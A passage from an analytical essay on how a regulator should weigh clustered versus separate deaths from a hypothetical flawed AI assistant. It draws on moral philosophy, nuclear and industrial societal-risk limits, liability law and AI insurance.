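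The $9 for pattern C also depends on treating the users as the whole population. If we include all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, the death of 100 million users is a very unequal outcome, and the control is again worth about $17.90 per user, even though the users' risks haven't changed. Fleurbaey treats this dependence on unaffected people as a serious challenge, since it can even require us to consider the well-being of people who are already dead.

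Fleurbaey has also worked with the philosopher Luc Bovens on gambles in which each person either lives or dies, including ones with correlated risks. Judging such a gamble by people's prospects requires only each person's chance of survival, but judging it by outcomes may require the probability of each combination of survivors, which regulators rarely have.

### Fairness in risk against avoiding catastrophe

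A regulator might want to be both fair about who bears a risk and especially careful about large accidents. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that these aims conflict if the badness of an accident depends only on the number of deaths.

Two people are enough to show why. Let D₁ be the badness of one death and D₂ the badness of two, and score no deaths as zero. We can let one particular person die for certain, which has a badness of D₁. Or we can share the risk, so that each person has a separate 1-in-2 chance. There is then an even chance of one death and a 1-in-4 chance of two, so the expected badness is ½D₁ + ¼D₂. Someone who prefers to share the risk must think that

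½D₁ + ¼D₂ < D₁

which simplifies to D₂ < 2D₁. Two deaths must be less than twice as bad as one. But a person who is especially averse to catastrophes thinks that two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one, so D₂ > 2D₁.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) tested attitudes to choices of this kind in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, and most people leaned towards avoiding catastrophe.

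A regulator can avoid the conflict by counting more than deaths. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, include the fairness of the process, the fairness of the outcome and the loss of life separately in one model. Every user of the assistant has the same risk under patterns A, B and C, so fairness between users' risks gives no reason to prefer any of them. The regulator can put extra weight on large accidents and account for unfair risks separately. Keeney's proof shows that a single scale of deaths can't do both, but it doesn't show that catastrophe aversion is a mistake.

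### Whether a death is worse in company

The main moral argument against catastrophe aversion starts from the assumption behind Ann's sum, that each death counts the same no matter how many others die. Steuwer thinks that respecting people as separate individuals means judging each loss by itself.

Some philosophers take the opposite view to the catastrophe-averse. Victor Tadros compares the certain death of one person with a gamble that has a 1-in-4 chance of killing nobody, an even chance of killing one person and a 1-in-4 chance of killing two. He prefers the gamble, because nobody experiences two deaths as a double loss and we have a special reason to avoid being certain of harm. Steuwer replies that this gives one victim's death less weight just because somebody else died too. The same reply works against anyone who gives the death more weight for that reason.

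Catastrophe aversion can also lead to more deaths. If clustered deaths count for a third more, pattern B's 100 expected deaths are as bad as 133 separate ones. The regulator should then be willing to replace pattern B with a version of pattern A in which 130 people die a year. On average, 30 more people would die each year to keep the deaths from happening together, and it is hard to see how the regulator could justify that to their families.

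The argument is convincing about what a person loses by dying, but it doesn't cover how a disaster affects the injured, the bereaved and everyone who depends on the same services.

### When mass harm makes each loss worse

A million deaths in one day would do damage that a hundred separate deaths would not. The dead would include doctors, paramedics and the engineers who keep the power on. As in the mass poisoning, hospitals would run out of beds, and people whom the flaw never touched might die for want of treatment. Relatives who would have taken in an orphan could be dead themselves. This is the best reply to the view that it makes no difference whether people are harmed together, because it relies only on each person's odds being worse, not on each death counting for more.

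Part of the reply depends on what the one-in-a-million figure measures. If it is a user's total chance of death, it already includes the effect of the bed shortage, so we can't count that again. If it comes from tests of how often the assistant gives dangerous advice, it probably assumes a working hospital and is too low for pattern B. A regulator is more likely to have a figure from tests.

The $12 control breaks even under pattern B if the disorder afterwards kills one more user for every three the flaw kills directly. Each user's risk is then a third higher, so removing 90% of it is worth $12 instead of $9.

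Lost compensation matters less. Suppose the developer would pay $1 million to the family of anyone the assistant killed, but has only $100 billion. It can pay every family in full under pattern A, but under pattern B a million families would get $100,000 each, which is $900,000 less than the full amount. Each user has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving a family with that shortfall, so removing 90% of that chance is worth 81 cents. This raises the value of the control only from $9 to $9.81.

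The effect on children depends on who dies together. If pattern B's victims are random, the yearly chance that the flaw kills both of a child's parents is 1 in 100 million. Even if a parent considered that outcome as bad as a second death of their own, a control that made the flaw ten times rarer would be worth only 9 cents more. But couples may share an account or rely on the same feature. If both parents always died together, the chance would be 1 in a million and the control would be worth $9 more to each parent. How deaths cluster within families could therefore matter more to users than how many strangers die.

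These reasons to fear pattern B depend on the effects of large disasters. They would be weaker if the million victims lived in a hundred countries whose hospitals could all cope. Under pattern C, the further losses would all fall on non-users.

### Extinction and weak complaints

Pattern C kills 100 million people, a little over 1% of humanity. A failure that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, which they consider very conservative, that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now and the expected loss of 100 million future lives. Anyone who counts those future lives has an overwhelming reason to treat extinction differently from 8,000 separate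 deaths. That reason depends on the larger total loss, so it doesn't show that clustering is bad when the losses are equal.

Contractualists have trouble using this reason. They may doubt that people who will never exist can object to anything. Curran sets that doubt aside and argues that such people's objections would usually be too weak anyway.

Curran's main case has nearly the same numbers as pattern C. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. The country faces a one-in-a-million chance that an AI catastrophe will kill everyone in it, and the research would halve that chance. In expectation, the research would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

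If we judge by prospects, each citizen can ask only for a one-in-two-million improvement in their chance of survival, while each patient can ask for their life. If the citizens' risks were independent, someone who judged by outcomes could still prefer the research, because Arthur could tell the patients that if he saved them, about 50 other people whom he could have saved would die. But if the citizens will all live or all die together, there is no outcome in which 50 of them die. Arthur is almost certain that nobody would die because he saved the patients, so each of the 100 million objections remains tiny whether we judge by prospects or by outcomes.

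Some contractualists let many weaker objections add up if they are serious enough compared with the strongest one. Curran thinks very small risks aren't serious enough. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, and crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him. Most of us think he must cross. If he can't refuse to help because of so small a risk, the same risk to each citizen shouldn't count against a patient's life.

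Curran recognises that this can be read as an argument against contractualism, since it also seems to rule out preparing for natural disasters when we could treat patients instead. The conflict is less severe for the assistant, because a user's one-in-a-million risk is weighed against a charge of $5 or $12 rather than another person's life. Curran's argument would matter if a government paid the $1.2 billion by closing hospital wards.

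### Calling on other principles

Frick accepts that contractualism alone can't decide every case. Suppose a miner called Jones is trapped, and we can either rescue him or spend the money on making the mine safer, which would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Frick would rescue Jones, because his objection is stronger than any other miner's, although we would expect to save two lives by letting him die. With 1,000 other miners, we would expect to save 20. Frick thinks that when enough miners would benefit, we should let Jones die, and he appeals to a separate principle about the total loss of life.

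Rüger answers that if Frick may appeal to a second principle, so may people who judge by outcomes. They could say that a million paralysed legs are too great a loss overall, and choose the risky vaccine after all. A theory is hard to test, and may add little of its own, if its defenders turn to another principle whenever it gives an unwelcome answer. The extra principle doesn't help with the glass boxes either. Sparing 25 people a loss of 0.5 each prevents a total loss of 12.5. The hostage who is killed loses 10, so the total also favours the killing.

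In the assistant's case, Frick's extra principle wouldn't distinguish between the three patterns, because the $12 control prevents the same 90 expected deaths under each. The regulator would need a principle that gives large accidents extra weight because they are large, and would have to defend it against the argument that this can lead to more deaths than it prevents.

### The $12 control under each view

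Each dollar figure below is the control's value to the user with the strongest relevant objection, except for Fleurbaey's formula, where it is the average value per user.

| View | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's own odds (Frick) | No, $9 | No, $9 | No, $9 |
| Odds after identifying the type of user at risk (Steuwer) | Yes, if some users are already doomed | Yes, $900, if the flaw would kill a particular type of user | No, $9 |
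| Ranked outcomes with discounting | Yes | Yes, $900 | No, $9 |
| Full information (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve) | Yes, if victims get at least a third more weight | No answer | No answer |
| Fleurbaey's formula with square roots | Yes, $18 | Yes, about $17.90 | No, $9, if only users count; yes, about $17.90, if everyone does |
| Every death counts the same | No | No | No |
| Clustered deaths count at least a third more | No | Yes | Yes |
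| Mass harm causes further deaths | No | Yes, with at least one more death for every three | Yes, if at least that many non-users die |

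## Setting a limit on large accidents

Regulators of nuclear reactors and chemical plants had to decide how much danger to accept even though philosophers disagreed about clustered deaths. All of them limit individual risk, the yearly chance that an accident kills a given person. Some also limit societal risk, the chance of accidents that kill many people together. A societal limit would give the imaginary assistant's regulator a reason to treat pattern B more strictly than pattern A, if someone can justify the level at which it is set.

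### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical goals for people who live near a nuclear plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden death from all other accidents, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The goals guide the people who write the rules but aren't legal requirements.

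Suppose a neighbour's yearly chance of dying in some other accident is 1 in 2,000. The plant may then add at most 1 in 2 million. By that standard, the assistant's one-in-a-million risk is twice the limit, and a control that removes 90% of the risk cuts it to a fifth of the limit. Both results hold under patterns A, B and C.

Critics objected that the goals don't limit how many people one accident may harm. In *Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety*, Bier, Corradini and colleagues (2014) point out that the cancer goal is a percentage of the risk people already face, so the number of deaths it permits grows with the population. If 2 in 1,000 neighbours die of cancer each year, the goal allows 0.2 deaths a year from a plant near 100,000 people and 10 from a plant near 5 million. The NRC's own advisory committee complained that this gave companies no incentive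 to build in remote places.

The committee had suggested something stricter in 1980. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, it wanted to limit total deaths and to count early deaths in large accidents more heavily, using a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. If the coefficient is an exponent, as its purpose implies, an accident that kills N people counts as N^1.2 deaths, so 100 deaths count as about 250.

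The committee called this a small element of risk aversion, but its effect becomes large when many people die. Each death in pattern B would count about 16 times as much, and the $12 control would be worth about $143 to each user instead of $9. Even a flaw that killed five people at a time would justify the control. The 1986 goals include no such coefficient.

Bier and colleagues instead criticize the goals for counting only deaths from radiation. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the authorities evacuated nearly 500,000 people, and about 150,000 still couldn't return two years later. By one estimate, the evacuation killed more people than the radiation eventually will. Because evacuation keeps radiation doses low, a plant can meet almost any cancer goal if the authorities evacuate enough people.

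They therefore propose counting the people who would have to leave home for at least a year. They simulated severe accidents at five American plants, using the actual weather on 24 dates. At the most populous site, the worst type of accident they modelled could displace more than a million people, while at a plant in the South the figure was almost always below 100. The measure partly depends on policy, because the authorities could reduce the number by letting people stay in places with higher radiation doses.

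The 2026 rule changes were not the ones these critics wanted. In March the NRC completed Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules designed for advanced reactors. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) said that applicants under Part 53 may use the 1986 health goals or another acceptable approach. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) adds that companies may now use an assessment of societal risk to justify a site in a densely populated area. Societal risk has therefore entered the rules mainly as a way to get permission to build near people. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC also proposed in July to stop requiring plants to keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable, and to rely more on explicit numerical limits.

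### The British figure and the Dutch line

British regulators consider an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) sets out this limit alongside those for individuals. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In between, a company must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

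Companies often confuse the two kinds of limit. An individual limit protects each person separately and doesn't change with the number of people exposed. But Stanley and colleagues have seen companies argue that if one person may face a risk of 1 in 100,000, then ten people may face only 1 in a million.

A single figure for 50 deaths doesn't say how often an accident may kill 5,000. To extend it, someone has to choose the slope of a line on an F-N graph, whose axes are logarithmic. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, used a slope of −1. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer, and the limit is

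F = 0.01/N

where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Dutch authorities have long used a steeper guide value for sites with dangerous substances, F = 0.001/N². Its slope is −2, so an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times rarer.

| Accidents killing at least | British figure extended at slope −1 | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
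| 100 people | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 billion years |

Suppose a site can have only one kind of accident. With a slope of −1, the limit allows 0.01 expected deaths a year whether the accident would kill 10 people or 1,000. With the Dutch slope, it allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year if the accident would kill 10 people, but only 0.000001 if it would kill 1,000. A limit is therefore averse to catastrophe only if its slope is steeper than −1.

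### Applying the limits to the assistant

The British figure, extended to a million deaths, allows one such accident in 100 million years. Pattern B has a 1-in-10,000 chance of one each year, which is 10,000 times the limit. It is therefore intolerable for society, even though each user's risk is at the edge of what British regulators consider broadly acceptable. Pattern A complies with the British figure because no single accident kills 50 people.

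This difference between patterns A and B comes from starting the limit at 50 deaths. If the same line extended down to one death, it would allow one fatal accident in 100 years, and pattern A, with 100 a year, would exceed it.

| Pattern | Times over the British line, extended both ways | Times over the Dutch line, extended both ways |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 100 billion |
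| C | 10,000 | 10 trillion |

The British line can't separate the three patterns once it covers accidents of every size. The Dutch line can, but it would allow a million deaths only once in a million billion years, and no amount of testing could establish a frequency that low.

Either limit would forbid the assistant under pattern B even with the $12 control, since the risk would still be a thousand times above the British line. British practice offers a better argument for the control. HSE assumed in its guidance that companies should sometimes spend more on a safety measure than its benefits are worth, by a factor that rises with the risk and might reach 10. The $12 control costs only 1.33 times its $9 benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal advice that judgements about this factor should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A regulator who followed that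 advice could easily require the control under pattern B.

In practice HSE was more cautious. In its guidance, it told inspectors not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and asked companies to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. Because researchers had recently questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, HSE also preferred to compare sites by expected deaths, which are equal for the three patterns.

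### Why a limit for one site doesn't fit a national product

The British figure comes from industrial accidents. In its guidance, HSE converts its line into a total of 75,000, apparently in millionths of a death per year. Adding up F for every N from 1 to 1,000 gives the same result, 0.075 deaths a year, so HSE probably stopped the calculation at about 1,000 deaths. Pattern B's accident is a thousand times larger.

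The limit also applies to each site separately. Britain had about 1,400 major-hazard sites in the 2000s, and official estimates put about 50 of them above the limit. If all 1,400 had been exactly at the limit, an accident killing 50 or more people would have happened somewhere in Britain about once every three and a half years. A nationwide AI product is more like the whole industry than like one chemical works. If the assistant were given the combined allowance of 1,400 sites, it would be permitted to cause a million deaths about once in 71,000 years. Pattern B would cause them at only seven times that rate, and a control that removed 90% of the risk would bring it within the combined allowance.

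A developer could also comply by dividing the product. Suppose 10,000 companies each sell the assistant to 10,000 people, and each version has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a flaw that kills 1% of its users. Each flaw would kill 100 people, and 1 in 10,000 is the highest yearly chance the British line allows for 100 deaths. Every company would comply, though each user's risk and the total expected deaths would be the same as before. Dividing the product does prevent a huge accident if the flaws are independent, but if every company uses the same model, an accident that kills a million people is as likely as before.

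Nobody could show that a new AI system meets a limit of 1 in 100 million a year. The NRC's advisory committee faced a milder form of this problem in 1980. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a reactor's fuel would melt much less than once in 10,000 years, so it proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt would release a lot of radiation. An AI regulator could similarly set one limit on how often dangerous faults get through testing and another on how many users a fault can reach.

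### What a death toll leaves out

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) object to any rule that judges an accident only by the number of deaths. They argue that the damage an accident does to society depends partly on what people learn from it. A train crash that kills many people may change little if everyone already understands the danger, while a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can have enormous effects if it makes people think worse accidents are likely. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to costly new rules and increased opposition to nuclear power.

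The robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan also killed nobody, so it wouldn't appear on an F-N curve for deaths. Beijing still suspended new approvals afterwards.

Slovic and colleagues conclude that regulators should model the consequences of each kind of accident instead of applying a formula to the death toll. This works well for foreseeable effects such as lost services. Public alarm is harder to handle, because people may draw the wrong lesson from an accident. If a regulator counts all the resulting fear as a harm, it will spend more on dangers that people overestimate.

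### Limits that lead to inconsistent choices

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) accept that large accidents may deserve extra weight, but argue that a line on a graph is the wrong way to add it. A system fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however far below the line the rest of the curve is.

Suppose the limit is the British line up to 1,000 deaths. One plant's curve lies exactly on the line, so it passes. It has 0.075 expected deaths a year and could have an accident that kills 1,000 people. Another plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and is expected once in 5,000 years. It fails because the line allows such an accident only once in 10,000 years. Yet the second plant has 0.02 expected deaths a year, and its worst accident would kill a tenth as many people.

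The rule can also give contradictory answers before and after we learn a fact. Design P has a yearly chance of 1.5 in 10,000 of killing 100 people, and design Q has a yearly chance of 1.5 in 1,000 of killing 10. Both are 50% over the British line. If we toss a coin to decide which to build, then before the toss the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 100 people is 0.75 in 10,000, and the chance of one that kills at least 10 is 0.825 in 1,000. Both chances are within the limits, so the rule allows the coin toss, but once we know the result, it forbids the chosen design.

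Evans and Verlander recommend giving each possible accident a score for how bad it is and comparing the expected scores of different designs. A mixture of two designs can never score better than the better design alone. The scores can treat an accident that harms ten times as many people as more than ten times as bad, and they can include the consequences that concern Slovic and colleagues. But the regulator has to defend every score, whereas an inspector can check a curve against a line in a few minutes. It may be reasonable to use the line to decide which systems need a closer look, and the scores to decide what to do about them.

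### Whether people are averse to catastrophe

Regulators who choose a steep line sometimes appeal to public opinion. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) reviewed studies that asked people to choose between risks with the same expected number of deaths. They found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it, although 1982 tests by Hammerton and colleagues had supported it.

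One possible explanation is that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Pattern A kills about a hundred people every year, while pattern B gives a 99.99% chance that nobody dies, so someone who hopes to save everyone may well prefer B. Another possible explanation is that people become less sensitive to additional deaths as the number grows, so a million deaths don't feel ten times as bad as 100,000.

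Neither explanation shows that these preferences are wise, and a regulator might reasonably ignore a preference that comes from failing to imagine a million deaths. Hypothetical choices between death tolls also don't measure what people think about overwhelmed hospitals or a damaged economy. But the review undermines the claim that the public demands a steep line. A regulator who wants one has to defend it by pointing to the effects of large accidents or by making a moral argument.

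### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

All these limits require an estimate of how often an accident will happen, which regulators may not have. For such cases, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that it makes sense to take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes neglect the expected harm from unlikely disasters, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Regulators may also be able to list the possible outcomes but not assign them probabilities.

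Neglect and delay are reasons to act on the ordinary calculation, which still gives $9 for the assistant. Only uncertainty could justify spending more. One rule for uncertain cases, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein would use it only in some circumstances, taking into account the precaution's cost and the dangers it creates.

The main criticism is that we can imagine almost any decision, or its opposite, leading to catastrophe. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson compared a similar principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. But a different god might punish the same belief. Likewise, withholding the assistant might prevent a disaster caused by a flaw, or it might prevent someone from detecting a pandemic in time. Sunstein himself had criticised broader precautionary principles for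 ignoring the risks of precaution. His version helps a regulator only if there is better evidence for one catastrophe than for the other, and then the regulator has at least a rough idea of the odds after all.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He showed that when we have little evidence about extreme outcomes, the probability we assign to them can fall slowly as they get worse (a "heavy tail"). If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the expected loss has no limit. In his model, society would then give up almost everything to reduce the risk.

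Suppose an F-N curve follows F = 0.01/√N, which falls more slowly than the British line. The expected total is about 0.6 deaths a year if we count accidents of up to 1,000 deaths, 20 if we count up to a million, and 200 if we count up to 100 million. This total depends almost entirely on the largest accident the analyst chooses to include.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. In particular, the harm from losing the last of society's resources must grow without limit. An accident can't kill more people than exist, so the expected number of deaths is always finite. Weitzman recognised that some cap was necessary, but stressed that the results could depend heavily on where it was set. For the assistant, the cap is 100 million deaths if only users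 are at risk and about 8 billion if everyone is. A regulator should therefore calculate the value of a control with several caps, and be suspicious if the control is justified only with the highest.

### The choices left to an AI regulator

Before setting a limit, a regulator has to decide what counts as one accident. If the assistant gave the wrong dose for a rare drug and people died from it over the course of a year, the British figure would apply only if the regulator counted those deaths as a single accident. If several products use the same model, the limit should apply to the model, since otherwise each company would have its own allowance for the same flaw.

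The regulator also has to choose which harms to count. Some AI statutes define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. *A Re-look at the US NRC Safety Goals* suggests a goal for reactors based on the cost of damage, with hurricanes as the comparison. Bier and colleagues consider displaced people, and an AI regulator might similarly count people who lose an essential service for more than a day. Without such a measure, a developer could meet a limit on deaths by shutting the assistant down at the first sign of trouble, even if hospitals depended on it.

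The NRC's advisory committee called setting the limit mainly a social and political task, separate from the technical work of estimating risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* takes a similar view. HSE will consider a ban even when experts think a danger is under control, if democratic processes show that society disagrees. The document describes such bans as rare and gives the example of a rule that keeps people under 18 out of certain work with lead.

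Part 53 gives the applicant more discretion by letting it propose a measure of risk for the NRC to review. That would be dangerous for AI if the regulator had little expertise of its own. The assistant's developer would naturally propose measuring the risk to each user, and by that measure patterns A and B are equally safe. A legislature can't estimate how often an update will fail, but it can require developers to report how many people one failure could kill, and it can decide how much extra the public should pay to prevent the largest accidents.

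## Choosing between rules before release and liability afterwards

Even a regulator who gives large accidents no extra weight wants the developer to adopt the $5 control. But whether the law has to require it, or the prospect of being sued is enough, depends on whether the deaths are spread out over time or happen at once, because a developer can pay damages for a hundred deaths a year but not for a million in a day.

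### A bill nobody can pay

If courts award $10 million for each death, the assistant's expected harm is $1 billion a year under every pattern. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion. Under pattern A, it owes about $1 billion each year and pays in full. Under pattern B, it would owe $10 trillion if the flaw caused harm, but could pay only a tenth of that before going bankrupt. With a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $1 trillion, its expected payment is $100 million a year.

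| Pattern | Bill when people die | Developer's expected payment per year | Yearly saving from the $5 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about $1 billion, every year | $1 billion | $900 million |
| B | $10 trillion | $100 million | $90 million |
| C | $1,000 trillion | $1 million | $0.9 million |

The control costs $500 million a year. Under pattern A it saves the developer $900 million in damages, so a developer that cares only about money will buy it without being required to. Under pattern B it prevents the same 90 expected deaths but saves the developer only $90 million. Users might insist on the control if they knew about the danger, but they would probably have seen years of use without a death, so only a law can reliably secure it.

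This argument for rules before release depends on who pays for a disaster, and it holds even if every death counts equally. It supports only the $5 control, because the $12 control costs more than it is worth to users, however the developer pays.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm spends x on care, an accident then has probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

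x + p(x)h

But a firm whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y, so if it doesn't mind risk it minimises x + p(x)y and takes too little care. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million in assets that could cause billions in losses with a nuclear plant. The company may spend too little on the plant's safety, and may build the plant when it would be better not to.

The developer also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller if the smaller disaster would still bankrupt it. Suppose the $5 control limits the deaths to 100,000 without making the flaw rarer. The bill falls from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, which would still take everything the developer has. The control prevents 90 expected deaths a year but saves the developer nothing in damages. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people: once the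 damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, further harm makes no difference to the company's finances.

J. Mark Ramseyer, a legal scholar, thinks this happened at Fukushima. In his account, Tokyo Electric built its reactors as it did because it would never have to pay more than its net assets for a meltdown. The company certainly had that incentive, but it is hard to prove that the incentive explains its decisions. Managers may also give bankruptcy more weight than the company's financial loss, since they would lose their jobs and reputations. But under pattern B, the developer would find the control worth buying only if it treated its own bankruptcy as a loss of about $5.6 trillion or more.

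Replacing strict liability with negligence would help a little. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that negligence therefore gives firms a stronger incentive to take care. If courts would treat the $5 control as sufficient care, the developer could spend $500 million to avoid the whole expected payment of $100 million, instead of nine-tenths of it. It still wouldn't do so, because the control would pay for itself only if the developer had assets of at least $5 trillion, compared with $5.6 trillion under strict liability.

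### Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Developers usually know their own products better than a regulator does, which favours liability because they can choose precautions to suit each product. A regulator may have to set one standard for everybody. If a rival assistant has a risk of only 1 in 10 million, the $5 control is worth 90 cents to each of its users, so a uniform rule wastes $4.10 per user. The developer's advantage is smaller for shared failures. It can't learn the yearly chance of the flaw in pattern B from its own records, and a regulator that tests several companies' models may find common weaknesses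 that no company could find alone.

Developers may escape lawsuits, which is a reason to prefer rules, especially under pattern A. When one patient dies after a wrong dose, the family may never find out that the assistant suggested it, whereas a million deaths in a day would be hard to miss. If only half the families sue and win, the control saves the developer $450 million, so the developer no longer buys it. Courts could correct this by doubling the damages in the cases that succeed. Under pattern B, increasing the damages does not help, because the developer has already lost everything.

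Contracts can also reduce a developer's liability. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a clinic pays $10,000 a year for an assistant on those terms and has to pay $10 million for a death, it can recover at most $10,000 from the developer. The patient's family isn't a party to that contract and may be able to sue the developer directly, but that will probably be harder than suing the clinic.

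Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts act only when somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect products that would never have hurt anyone. This advantage is weaker for AI, because one inspection of a model can protect 100 million people. The $5 control is worth $400 million a year more than it costs, so under pattern B a law requiring it is worthwhile as long as enforcement costs less than that.

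On these grounds, Shavell thinks it is broadly sensible that we leave typical accidents mainly to liability and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. A widely used AI system can cause both kinds of harm.

In an earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell proves that combining regulation and liability is often best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, and liability leads the most dangerous firms to exceed it. The standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, which saves the safer firms some money. But if firms can pay for very little of the harm, or victims seldom sue, regulation alone does just as well.

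The assistant's risk is probably a mixture. If half of its expected deaths are separate and half come from the flaw, the developer expects to pay $500 million a year for the separate deaths and $50 million for the flaw. The $5 control would save the developer $495 million, slightly less than the control costs. So a regulator who doesn't know the exact mixture can't safely assume that liability will lead the developer to adopt the control, even if people sue it regularly.

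Even with the control in place, pattern B leaves $100 million of expected harm a year. Once a developer has obeyed the safety rule, the rule gives it no further reason to consider whether the assistant is worth releasing at all. Liability for the remaining harm would give it a reason, although it would expect to pay only $10 million of the $100 million.

### Why insurers can pool separate losses

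An insurer can pay a bill that would ruin its customer, but only because most of its customers don't need the money in the same year. Suppose 1,000 clinics use AI tools, and each has a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, there are about ten a year, and an insurer with $20 million in reserve can pay them all in more than 99 years out of 100. That is $20,000 per clinic, while a clinic without insurance would need $1 million to cover a claim.

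Now suppose all the clinics use one model, and claims arise only when it fails for everyone. In 99 years out of 100, nobody claims. In the other year, the insurer owes $1 billion. The fair premium is still $10,000 per clinic, but the insurer collects only $10 million a year, and the failure could come before it has saved enough to pay. Recruiting more clinics doesn't help, because the possible bill grows as fast as the premiums. Recruiting clinics that use other companies' models helps only if those models fail separately, and the Zurich and St. Gallen study warned insurers not to assume that they do.

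An insurer of the assistant itself would be in a worse position. Under pattern A it could charge the developer a little over $1 billion a year and pay every family. Under pattern B the fair premium is also $1 billion, but the insurer would need 10,000 years of premiums to pay for one failure.

### The insurance market in 2026

American insurers have begun to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) cites an April report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests for these exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed for them in 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a lawyer might remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

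An insurer that has permission to use an exclusion may not apply it. AIG obtained permission for one but says it has no current plans to use it. CSIS reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of corporate policy. About 80% of the combinations are excluded, but ordinary liability policies can still cover injuries and physical damage caused by faulty AI. Because the assistant's victims die, some of its users' families could still benefit from such insurance.

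They wouldn't benefit much under pattern B, because insurance limits are low. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, which is 0.003% of pattern B's bill. CSIS attributes the low limits partly to the danger of a thousand losses at once, which Aon's Kevin Kalinich described.

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, a Swiss Re actuary, published in 1982. They include the size of the largest possible loss, whether losses occur randomly, and whether premiums would be affordable. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI and found that it fails three of them: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too big, and customers know much more about their own risk than insurers do.

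Shared failure is the main cause of the first of these. For the average loss, CSIS cites payouts and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a chatbot's mistake at Air Canada, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. CSIS treats these as the same kind of failure, which seems wrong. An insurer that priced mistakes and copyright separately would face a narrower range. The Geneva Association's full report calls the ratings "inherently subjective" and offers them as a basis for discussion.

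The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about separate losses, but their argument is less convincing for pattern B, where better data would help insurers understand the risk without enabling them to pool it. CSIS also has an interest in the dispute, because its sponsor, Fathom, developed the system of private safety inspectors that CSIS recommends.

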